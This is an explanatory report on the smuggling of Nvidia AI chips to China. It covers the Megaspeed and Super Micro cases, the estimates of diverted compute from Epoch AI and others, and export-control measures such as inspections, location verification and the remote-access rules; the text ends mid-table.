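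Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia's own doubts about Megaspeed began when the company refused, during a site visit, to let Nvidia staff inspect servers that were still in their boxes. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-ship list. Servers may still be boxed for an innocent reason, such as a data center that isn't ready, but an inspector who can't open the boxes can't rule out that they hold dummy servers or empty cases.

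Indonesian police searched a Megaspeed subsidiary for chips in early 2026, after a request from the FBI. They found empty server racks and no GPUs (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). This suggests nobody had installed the hardware there. It could have gone to China or another site, or it might never have arrived in Indonesia.

Manufacturers often lose sight of GPUs once distributors or server makers resell them, so investigators look for later sales in tender documents, customs records and court filings. In January 2024, Reuters reported that tender documents showed Chinese military bodies, state-run AI research institutes and universities buying small batches of Nvidia chips covered by US export restrictions. "Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority", a 2025 report from the Center for a New American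 Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling is hard to observe directly.

Several governments and companies then acted within a few weeks:

- **12 November:** EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the Justice Department was continuing a criminal investigation.
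- **13 November:** Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether chips imported by Megaspeed's local unit, Speedmatrix, had left the country again (AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026)). The ministry also denied ever having cleared Megaspeed, as Tan (2026), in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, reports, and said its earlier visits to the company's data centers were routine. Megaspeed announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.
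- **23 November:** The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other firms to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, as Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, reported.
- **3 December:** News broke that DayOne, a data-center landlord, had dropped Speedmatrix because of the listing (Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026)).

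Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule that blacklisted the seven firms. The rule cites a "significant risk" that they are involved, or will become involved, in diversion, but it doesn't state that any diversion took place. Suppliers now need a licence to send the firms anything covered by US export rules, and officials will normally refuse one.

Neither the United States nor Singapore had publicly charged Megaspeed by early December. Jensen Huang told the Senate that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that he also insisted Nvidia had complied with the rules. His admission concerns smuggling in general and doesn't settle what Megaspeed did.

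The most useful evidence would be a physical count:

chips to explain = chips imported − chips found at declared sites − documented lawful resales

Even a large number of missing chips wouldn't prove that they are in China. But a company that bought billions of dollars' worth of hardware to rent out should be able to say where the hardware is. An audit the company commissions will be convincing only if outsiders can choose which sites to inspect and open the boxes.

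### Through Europe and Hong Kong

American pressure on Southeast Asia has pushed some of the trade to Europe. People involved told the Financial Times that sellers began buying in Britain, France, Germany and Denmark in late 2025 and sending the hardware to mainland China through Hong Kong. TechSpot reports that they have done more of this in recent months.

The European route seems to be a poor substitute for the one through Southeast Asia, which could carry large training servers. The European route mostly carries individual chips, which buyers have to build into working systems in China, and the sources described it as smaller and less reliable. The crackdown raised the costs of transport and conversion, but Chinese prices then rose enough to cover them, so the arbitrage condition still held. Prices of some high-end chips in China doubled in six months.

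These accounts come from anonymous sellers, who may exaggerate the shortage to justify their prices. The detail about individual chips is more believable because it makes their product look worse.

Legal imports could have undercut the smugglers. The US government agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and by May 2026 it had approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD, according to a congressional committee cited by TechSpot. Most never shipped, partly because the Chinese government restricted imports. US export limits and Chinese import limits therefore both help to maintain the price gap.

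### Chips inside China Telecom's network

An outsider can sometimes detect a chip without any paperwork. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava said it had identified 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips in the network of the state-owned China Telecom. The United States has never allowed exports of that model to China. In response, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

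Thirty-two chips would fill four typical servers. Lava couldn't tell where the chips physically were. A network address shows who provides the connection, not where the machine is, and China Telecom also operates outside China and lets customers connect their own equipment to its network. The finding justifies asking China Telecom whose servers these are. It is reasonable to suspect that someone smuggled them into China, but the finding isn't enough to show it.

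### Sophgo and the chip in Huawei's processor

The suspected diversion in the Sophgo affair began at the chip factory and involved no resale of Nvidia hardware. Sophgo is a Chinese chip designer tied to Bitmain, the largest maker of Bitcoin-mining ASICs. Like Nvidia, it paid TSMC in Taiwan to make its chips. US rules barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, the Chinese technology company, without a licence.

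In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a TSMC-made chip inside. Reuters then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the chip matched one Sophgo had ordered and that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo. Reuters couldn't establish how the chip had ended up in Huawei's product.

Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. It said it had complied with the law and had given TSMC a detailed report to show that it was not involved. The United States added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. As with Megaspeed, this is an administrative decision about risk, not a conviction.

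If the reported match is correct, it closely ties Sophgo's order to Huawei's processor, because a chip design is too complex for two companies to arrive at the same one by chance. The match doesn't show who passed the chips on or whether Sophgo knew. Tracing worked here because TechInsights could buy the finished product and compare the silicon with what TSMC had made. That method wouldn't help with a smuggled Nvidia server, because its H100s would look exactly like those sold legally.

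## Estimating how much hardware has been diverted to China

To estimate the whole flow of smuggled chips from the known cases, an analyst has to decide how much of it went unnoticed:

total smuggled = chips in known cases ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

If the known cases involve 50,000 chips and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggled chips, the total is 200,000. The detection rate is hard to estimate because nobody can count the chips investigators missed. Analysts estimating miners' purchases could start from a network's hash rate, but there is no comparable public figure for restricted chips running in China.

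The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power for AI.

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second. The unit lets analysts add up different chips. A B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5, and an older A100 as about 0.3.

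The estimate covers only hardware physically in China. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which US rules generally allowed when Epoch published its report in April.

### From allegations to a total

Epoch first listed the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged for 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts that had clearly failed. The listed diversions total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that total.

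| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 |

Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The Megaspeed figure is the difference, about 50,000 GPUs that were unaccounted for but not necessarily in China.

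Epoch then corrects for two errors that pull in opposite directions. Some allegations are false or exaggerated, so it assumes that about 80% of what they describe is accurate. Most smuggling probably never comes to light, so it assumes a detection rate of about 25%. A simple version of the calculation is:

total smuggled = allegations × accuracy ÷ detection rate

| Detection rate | Calculation | H100-equivalents |
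|---|---|---|
| 10% | 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.10 | 2,256,000 |
| 25% | 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 | 902,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.80 | 282,000 |

Epoch's full model gives a median of about 530,000 for this side, well below the 902,000 in the middle row, mainly because it also discounts individual cases. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers went to China, along with anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. Using the midpoints of those two ranges cuts the starting figure from 282,000 to about 191,000, and the simple formula then gives 612,000.

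The rest of the difference probably comes from discounts on the smaller cases and from the use of a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates a total. The median of those totals may not equal the total the formula gives when every input is at its median.

Starting from 612,000 and changing one input at a time shows which assumptions matter most:

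| Input | Range Epoch considers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 10% to 80% | 1,530,000 to 191,000 |
| Megaspeed's missing chips that reached China | None to all | 434,000 to 790,000 |
| Accuracy of allegations | 61% to 94% | 467,000 to 719,000 |
| Super Micro servers that reached China | Half to all | 499,000 to 725,000 |

The detection rate affects the estimate far more than any other input, and it has the weakest support. Epoch's main text gives its range as 10–80%, but a footnote gives 10–60%. The model probably uses the footnote's range, because the geometric mean of that range is 24.5%, the same as the median Epoch reports.

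Epoch based its detection rate partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling is more like these crimes than like drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. The comparison is reasonable, but tax authorities can audit random taxpayers to estimate how much evasion they usually miss, and nobody can do that with chip smugglers.

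A single detection rate may also be wrong for such different cases. If investigators notice half of the large schemes but only a tenth of the small ones, the estimate falls from 612,000 to about 498,000. A flat 25% rate would mean that the undetected smuggling is as large as three more Super Micro cases, even if everything prosecutors suspect in that case is true.

News since April mainly concerns the Megaspeed input. According to the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026), Bloomberg reported in late November that banned Blackwell chips had turned up in Chinese data centers linked to Megaspeed and its former chief executive. If that is right, some of the missing chips may well have reached China, but the finding doesn't establish how many.

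### Counting sellers in China

The other half of Epoch's model starts from the market inside China, where dealers can sell restricted chips openly. It adapts a method from Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, the report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS):

total smuggled = number of vendors × chips per vendor ÷ share of chips sold through vendors

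In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found about 70 vendors advertising restricted Nvidia chips. Grunewald and Fist allowed for 38 to 150 vendors, roughly half to double that number, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch kept those ranges for 2024 and added an estimate that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through vendors.

The middle values are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips, which gives 143,000 chips for the year. But multiplying two uncertain numbers produces a very wide range. The lowest pair gives fewer than 8,000 chips before the last adjustment, and the highest gives 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but they explain why the upper end of this side of the model is so high.

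Epoch widened the range for 2025 to between 20 and 200 vendors because reporters had published fewer counts. It also allowed for much bigger vendors between April and July, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export rules. The Financial Times had reported that one vendor sold almost $400 million of hardware in that period. Over the two years, the vendor-based estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

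Vendors are hard to count. One seller may run several online shops, several sellers may advertise the same stock, and some may have no chips. The largest sellers may not advertise. Journal reporters made direct contact with only 25 of the 70 vendors.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Among sellers who stated how much stock they had, the average was 1,200 GPUs for server listings and 400 for card listings. If the other sellers had similar amounts, the listings would total about 98,000 GPUs. Grunewald and Fist treat this as evidence that the market exists, not as a measure of its size, partly because some listings are probably fake.

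Epoch's list may omit some large deals. Allen told the House science committee in *Written Testimony* that eight smuggling networks had each shown journalists evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. Epoch's list includes three brokers with deals of that size.

### Blending the two sides

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so counting the chips that leave and counting the chips that arrive should give the same total.

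| | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch gives the diversion side more weight, yet the combined median is closer to the resale figure. This is because Epoch averages random draws from the two sides, and both have a long upper tail. Suppose each side's estimate is equally likely to be 200,000, 500,000 or 1.6 million. Each side then has a median of 500,000, but five of the nine possible pairs average 900,000 or more, so the median of the averages is 900,000.

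Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval, because a very low draw from one rarely coincides with a very low draw from the other. This is justified only if their errors are independent. The estimates share several cases and rely on some of the same journalists, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the combined interval. Epoch calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, which is a little strong when its diversion estimate alone gives a 5% chance that the total is below 180,000.

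### Why similar estimates aren't independent checks

The other main estimate of the cumulative total is 452,000 H100-equivalents, from *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The table uses Epoch's conversions between chips and H100-equivalents for the CNAS estimate.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% interval in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
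| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | About 140,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

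The chip counts are fairly close. Epoch's totals in H100-equivalents are higher mainly because it assumes smugglers moved newer chips, with Blackwells making up about half of the 2025 total.

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share data and sources. ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100-equivalents adds its own estimate of 312,000 for 2025 to the CNAS median for 2024, which it counts as 140,000. The resale part of Epoch's estimate uses the CNAS ranges for vendors and sales. All three rely on much the same newspaper investigations, so if the reporters misjudged the size of the market, all three are wrong in the same direction.

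ChinaTalk's range for the total runs from the sum of the two years' lower bounds to the sum of their upper bounds. That is too wide unless both years' estimates are wrong in the same direction.

These estimates can change quickly. In 2023 Grunewald and Fist thought there was an even chance that a determined smuggling effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median for that year was 11 times higher. The Super Micro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

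The CNAS model also assigned only a 20% chance that smugglers were using sham cloud companies to place large orders in 2024. Megaspeed, a cloud company, is now the second-largest case on Epoch's list. Nobody has proved that it smuggled anything, but a model based on small vendors could leave out large orders placed through sham cloud companies.

ChinaTalk made one more independent check, in which a colleague estimated China's total computing power from what its AI companies would need to train and run their models. This method and ChinaTalk's original one both gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. But smuggled chips make up only 16% of ChinaTalk's total, and chips rented abroad make up more than twice as much, so the totals could still roughly agree even if the smuggling estimate were far too high or too low.

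### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

Customs records offer a test that doesn't depend on informants or indictments. In September 2026, Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared what the two countries recorded for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion worth of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion worth of server exports to China. (Juniewicz also wrote Epoch's smuggling model, but the data are new.)

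Smuggling could produce such a gap because smugglers have more reason to lie about goods leaving Malaysia than about goods entering China. In October 2026 Malaysia seized servers worth $12.2 million declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If the shipment had got through, Malaysia would not have recorded it as a server export.

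At the Super Micro case's average price, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or just over a quarter of Epoch's median estimate. Epoch's list of cases may already include some of those servers, so the two figures can't be added.

The gap could also have innocent causes. Customs offices usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are shipped next. If a company assembles a server in Malaysia and sells it through Hong Kong, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Malaysia makes many servers. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese company Wiwynn has assembled server racks there since 2023, and that a new Super Micro plant can ship up to 5,000 racks a month.

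Many of those servers could have been legal in China, since they might have contained ordinary processors or H20 chips sold before April 2025. Other common causes of mismatched figures seem too small to explain this gap. For example, import values usually include freight and insurance, but those don't raise a server's price sixfold.

An analyst could test the innocent explanation by checking whether Malaysia recorded about $3 billion in extra server exports to Hong Kong or Singapore. The average price per machine would also help, since an AI server costs many times as much as an ordinary one.

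Server shipments to Malaysia are weaker evidence of diversion. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. That is easily enough to supply the missing servers, but Malaysia was also building data centers, and buyers may have been stocking up before a new US export rule.

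### Nvidia's "drop in the bucket"

Whether Nvidia was right to call smuggling "a drop in the bucket" depends on the bucket.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that hardware diverted to China amounts to about 3% of the world's AI computing power. At Super Micro prices, that hardware would be worth about $12 billion over two years, or less than 6% of Nvidia's revenue for the year to January 2026 alone. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI judged that smuggling was unlikely to close much of the gap between Chinese companies and the largest American cloud companies.

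The controls are meant to limit China's computing power rather than Nvidia's sales. Smuggled chips make up about a third of that computing power by Epoch's median estimate. They would make up about a fifth at the bottom of Epoch's range and more than half at the top.

Nvidia also isn't in a good position to know the total, because it can't follow its chips through the supply chain. In July 2025 it was still saying that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Jensen Huang acknowledged the smuggling in December 2026 and also told senators that Nvidia could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia CEO Tells Senators Computers With Its Chips Are Being Smuggled* (2026).

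Nvidia's stronger argument is that smuggled chips may be less useful because it doesn't service them. ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well they work in large clusters without that support. Counting in H100-equivalents gives a chip that keeps failing the same weight as one in a well-run data center.

In November 2026, researchers found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). This is evidence that the chips were used, but it doesn't show that they were in China, because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad.

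### What resale prices add

Prices give a second way to judge the controls. If restricted chips cost far more in China than elsewhere, the controls are making them scarce or risky to supply. If they cost only slightly more, buyers either can get them easily or don't want them much.

Grunewald and Fist found a median resale price of 1.3 times the list price in reports up to 2024, with deliveries taking weeks rather than months. Epoch AI suggests that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged. Three large H100 deals on Epoch's list show why the figures differ:

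| Broker | Chips | Resale price per chip | Epoch's original price per chip | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie Zhou | 2,000 | $51,500 | $25,000 | 106% |
| "William" | 2,400 | $50,000 | Not given | Not given |
| "Mike" | 4,800 | $47,900 | $37,500 | 28% |

The three brokers charged nearly the same price per chip. Their markups look very different because they are calculated from very different original prices. One original price may cover only the chip, while another may include a share of the server. Analysts should therefore compare markups on complete servers.

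The markup limits the share of shipments a trader can lose and still break even. In the earlier example of a $227,000 server with $25,000 in other costs, a trader selling at 1.3 times the purchase price breaks even after losing about 15% of shipments. At twice the purchase price, the trader can lose about 44%. A typical markup of 30% therefore suggests that smugglers in 2024 expected to lose few shipments.

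Markups don't measure volume, though. A low markup could mean that smugglers were supplying plenty of chips, or that buyers were content with legal H20s and rented chips. Grunewald and Fist also cite a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage at the time.

Sellers in China described sharp price rises in 2026, which suggests that the controls, together with Beijing's own import limits, have become more effective. Epoch's estimate stops at the end of 2025, so it can't show whether the volume of diverted hardware has fallen.

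### Data that would narrow the range

Knowing the detection rate more precisely would improve the estimate most. If analysts knew the rate was between 20% and 30%, the simple estimate would range from 510,000 to 765,000, compared with 191,000 to 1.5 million now.

Researchers could estimate the share of diverted chips that investigators detect by collecting serial numbers from a broad sample of restricted chips in China and counting how many came from schemes investigators already knew about. If 200 out of 1,000 did, the detection rate would be about 20%. The numbers would have to come from the chips themselves, because smugglers have copied serial numbers from servers already in China onto other machines to fool inspectors, according to Allen. Collecting the sample would also be difficult. Grunewald and Fist warn that researchers working inside China risk retaliation from the government,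 and that Chinese law and a US-China agreement limit American investigations there.

Keeping better records outside China is more realistic. Grunewald and Fist propose that owners report to the US Commerce Department whenever they move or sell more than 100 controlled items abroad within three months. Each report would give the serial numbers, the new owner and the new location. Inspectors could then look for particular chips instead of comparing totals. The rule would cover only movements after it took effect, so it would do little to show how many chips had already reached China.

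For those earlier chips, the two largest cases offer the best chance of improving the estimate. Evidence at the Super Micro trial could show how much of the $2.5 billion went to China, and a credible audit of Megaspeed could account for its 50,000 missing GPUs. With everything else held at its midpoint, settling the Megaspeed question alone could move the simple estimate up or down by as much as 180,000.

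## Choosing and judging controls on where hardware ends up

Governments have to choose controls without knowing how many chips get past the existing ones. They can have sellers check buyers, require licences, inspect hardware after delivery, require chips to have location verification, restrict who may rent them, and prosecute smugglers. These measures let officials see different parts of the trade, and people have already found ways around most of them.

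### Checking the buyer

Checking a buyer costs little compared with the price of an AI server. A seller can look up who owns the company, visit its office and ask what it needs the chips for. In the Houston case, Hao Global bought H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) quotes a US attorney who called Hao Global "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources". An afternoon of checks should have raised doubts about the company.

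It also helps to check whether the buyer has arranged enough power to run the servers at the declared site. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a thousand such servers need about 10 megawatts, not counting cooling. A buyer with no contract for that much power at the site probably doesn't plan to run them there.

Sellers lose money by turning customers away. Nvidia also had little reason to look hard for diversion while it was denying that any took place. Jensen Huang first acknowledged the smuggling in his Senate testimony of 3 December 2026, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Two months earlier, US officials had reportedly pointed to gaps in the company's due diligence (Dent, *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse*, 2026).

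Server makers that buy Nvidia's chips are responsible for much of the checking, and prosecutors say insiders at one of them, Super Micro, helped a buyer give false answers. Grunewald and Fist point out that AI chip companies have much less experience with sensitive exports than defense companies. They want chip companies to tighten their checks, require distributors to do the same, and report these measures to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

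Even a thorough check covers only what the seller can learn before the sale. A real cloud company with a real data center can pass the check and resell its servers a year later.

### Licensing the sale

A licence requirement moves the decision to the government, which can consult intelligence reports that sellers never see, but this doesn't guarantee a careful decision. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the Commerce Department approved sales of H200 chips to New Matrix, a Chinese firm whose office near Beijing appeared vacant. Chinese corporate records linked the firm's owners to Wise Road Capital, an investment company the department had blacklisted in 2024.

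An office that looks empty is weak evidence, since the company might work somewhere else. The link to a blacklisted investor is more troubling because officials could have looked for it in company records. Because the department approved the sales, any chips New Matrix received would be lawful exports. Estimates of smuggling would leave them out, even if they went to the kind of buyer the controls are meant to stop.

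The Senate banking committee also wants to question the department and has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

Licences also make lawful buyers wait. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers with an American parent company can qualify for an exemption, but a Malaysian startup with no connection to China can't. The choice of countries is blunt but has some basis, since Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand appear repeatedly in the court cases.

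### Inspecting the hardware

An inspector can find out whether servers are still where the buyer said they would be. Testing every machine in a large data center takes too long, but a random sample works well. If a fraction f of the servers is missing or fake, an inspector who tests n of them has roughly this chance of finding at least one:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share missing or fake | Testing 10 servers | Testing 30 servers | Testing 100 servers |
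|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | Almost 100% |

The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers. Testing a handful at random would very likely have exposed them, so the inspections didn't need a larger sample. Because looking at boxes and labels isn't enough, an inspector should pick a server, switch it on and have its GPUs sign a random number with the secret keys that Nvidia builds into its recent data-center chips. Neither a dummy nor an ordinary server with a copied serial number can do that.

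Inspections also work better when they come as a surprise. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department rely on "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this word allows visits at predictable intervals, which would give a smuggler time to prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound and fits what prosecutors say happened before the Super Micro inspections.

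Inspections need staff and travel money, and BIS has had little of either to spare. In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist put its annual budget at $191 million, including about $55 million for enforcement. They estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The White House had requested $313 million for BIS for the 2026 financial year. The $122 million increase is less than a quarter of the value of the servers that prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants diverted in about three weeks.

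### Timing a chip's reply

A false location is harder to fake than false paperwork, because no signal travels faster than light. In a location check, a trusted computer sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the computer measures how long the reply took:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Radio signals travel about 50% faster, which raises the limit to 1,500 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, unless somebody has stolen its key.

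Slow networks can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. An honest owner with a poor connection might therefore fail the location test, but a smuggler in Shenzhen can't pass it by speeding up the reply.

Researchers at CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That corresponds to a timing error of about a third of a millisecond. Checks this accurate can distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shenzhen, but not a declared data center from a warehouse across town where someone is holding a server before shipping it abroad.

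### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia already has software that does something like this. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from server data and communication delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

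Nvidia reportedly already required companies in Southeast Asia to join its monitoring program to have official partner status (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). It is also creating a post for a compliance chief, who will report to both Huang and the board, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

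The new requirement is weaker than it sounds. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date. Megaspeed alone had imported more GPUs than the roughly 100,000 the tool was covering. Mills, citing Bloomberg, says that joining the earlier program didn't automatically mean sharing location data with Nvidia or the US government. If nobody outside the company sees the data, the tool doesn't expose dishonest customers, though it does help honest ones prove where their chips are.

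A smuggler can also disconnect a server so that its chips stop reporting. Suppose 100,000 chips are supposed to report, smugglers have taken 500 of them, and 2% of the others are offline for repairs or a move. About 2,500 chips are then not reporting, and about one in five of those has been smuggled. A list of these chips is a very good starting point for an inspector, but it isn't enough evidence to accuse any particular owner.

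### Restricting remote use

A Chinese company that can't import a chip may be able to rent one in Malaysia instead. At the Senate hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott complained about reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

The 19 November rule is meant to close this route. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The rule also applies if a data center's owner later starts renting its chips to such companies. Operators already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

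The rule sets the limit at a total processing performance of 12 million. Processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its processing performance is 15,832. The limit therefore equals about 758 H100s or roughly 300 B200s.

A customer could try to stay under the limit by renting 700 H100s at each of ten sites. The rule adds up the computing power of data centers that work together over a network, so it would probably apply to anyone using all ten to train one large model. Someone running a chatbot doesn't need the sites to work together and could still rent 7,000 chips from ten unrelated operators.

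Cloud companies can see who pays for an account and how much computing power it uses, though a front company can hide the real customer just as it can when buying servers. A cloud company can cut off a suspicious customer the same day, whereas a chip maker cannot recover a server that has reached Shenzhen. But operators have to find out who ultimately owns each customer and may have to keep Chinese customers' computing separate from everyone else's. Morrison Foerster also calls the rule's claims about the legality of some earlier rentals "contestable", so operators may not know whether they have already broken the law.

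The bureau said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around hardware restrictions (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). The rule does this indirectly, by controlling the chips. In April, a congressional committee had called for a law that would let BIS restrict cloud access directly (Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026)).

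ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies get more than twice as much computing power from chips rented abroad as from smuggled ones. Restricting rental could therefore reduce China's computing power more than ending smuggling would. But it would also make smuggled chips more valuable to companies that can no longer rent.

### Prosecuting smugglers

Investigators with a warrant can read emails, trace payments and watch security footage, so they learn far more than an auditor. But they arrive late. The Super Micro trial is due almost two years after the servers allegedly went to China, and somebody will presumably have been using them the whole time. Some suspects are also in countries that won't extradite them. Grunewald and Fist write that smuggling American technology to China has rarely led to penalties.

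Grunewald and Fist suggest paying insiders to report smuggling. The SEC gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to, and has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011. Grunewald and Fist think several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million. At the SEC's rates, a warehouse manager who reported a scheme that size could receive $20 million to $60 million, probably much more than a smuggler would pay for silence. However, the reward depends on collecting the penalty, and a shell company usually can't pay it.

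### What Congress was considering in December 2026

Lawmakers spent 2026 trying to add three chip bills to the annual defense bill. Beijing had objected to the plan in July, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December, shortly before Huang's hearing began. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what each one would do:

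| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
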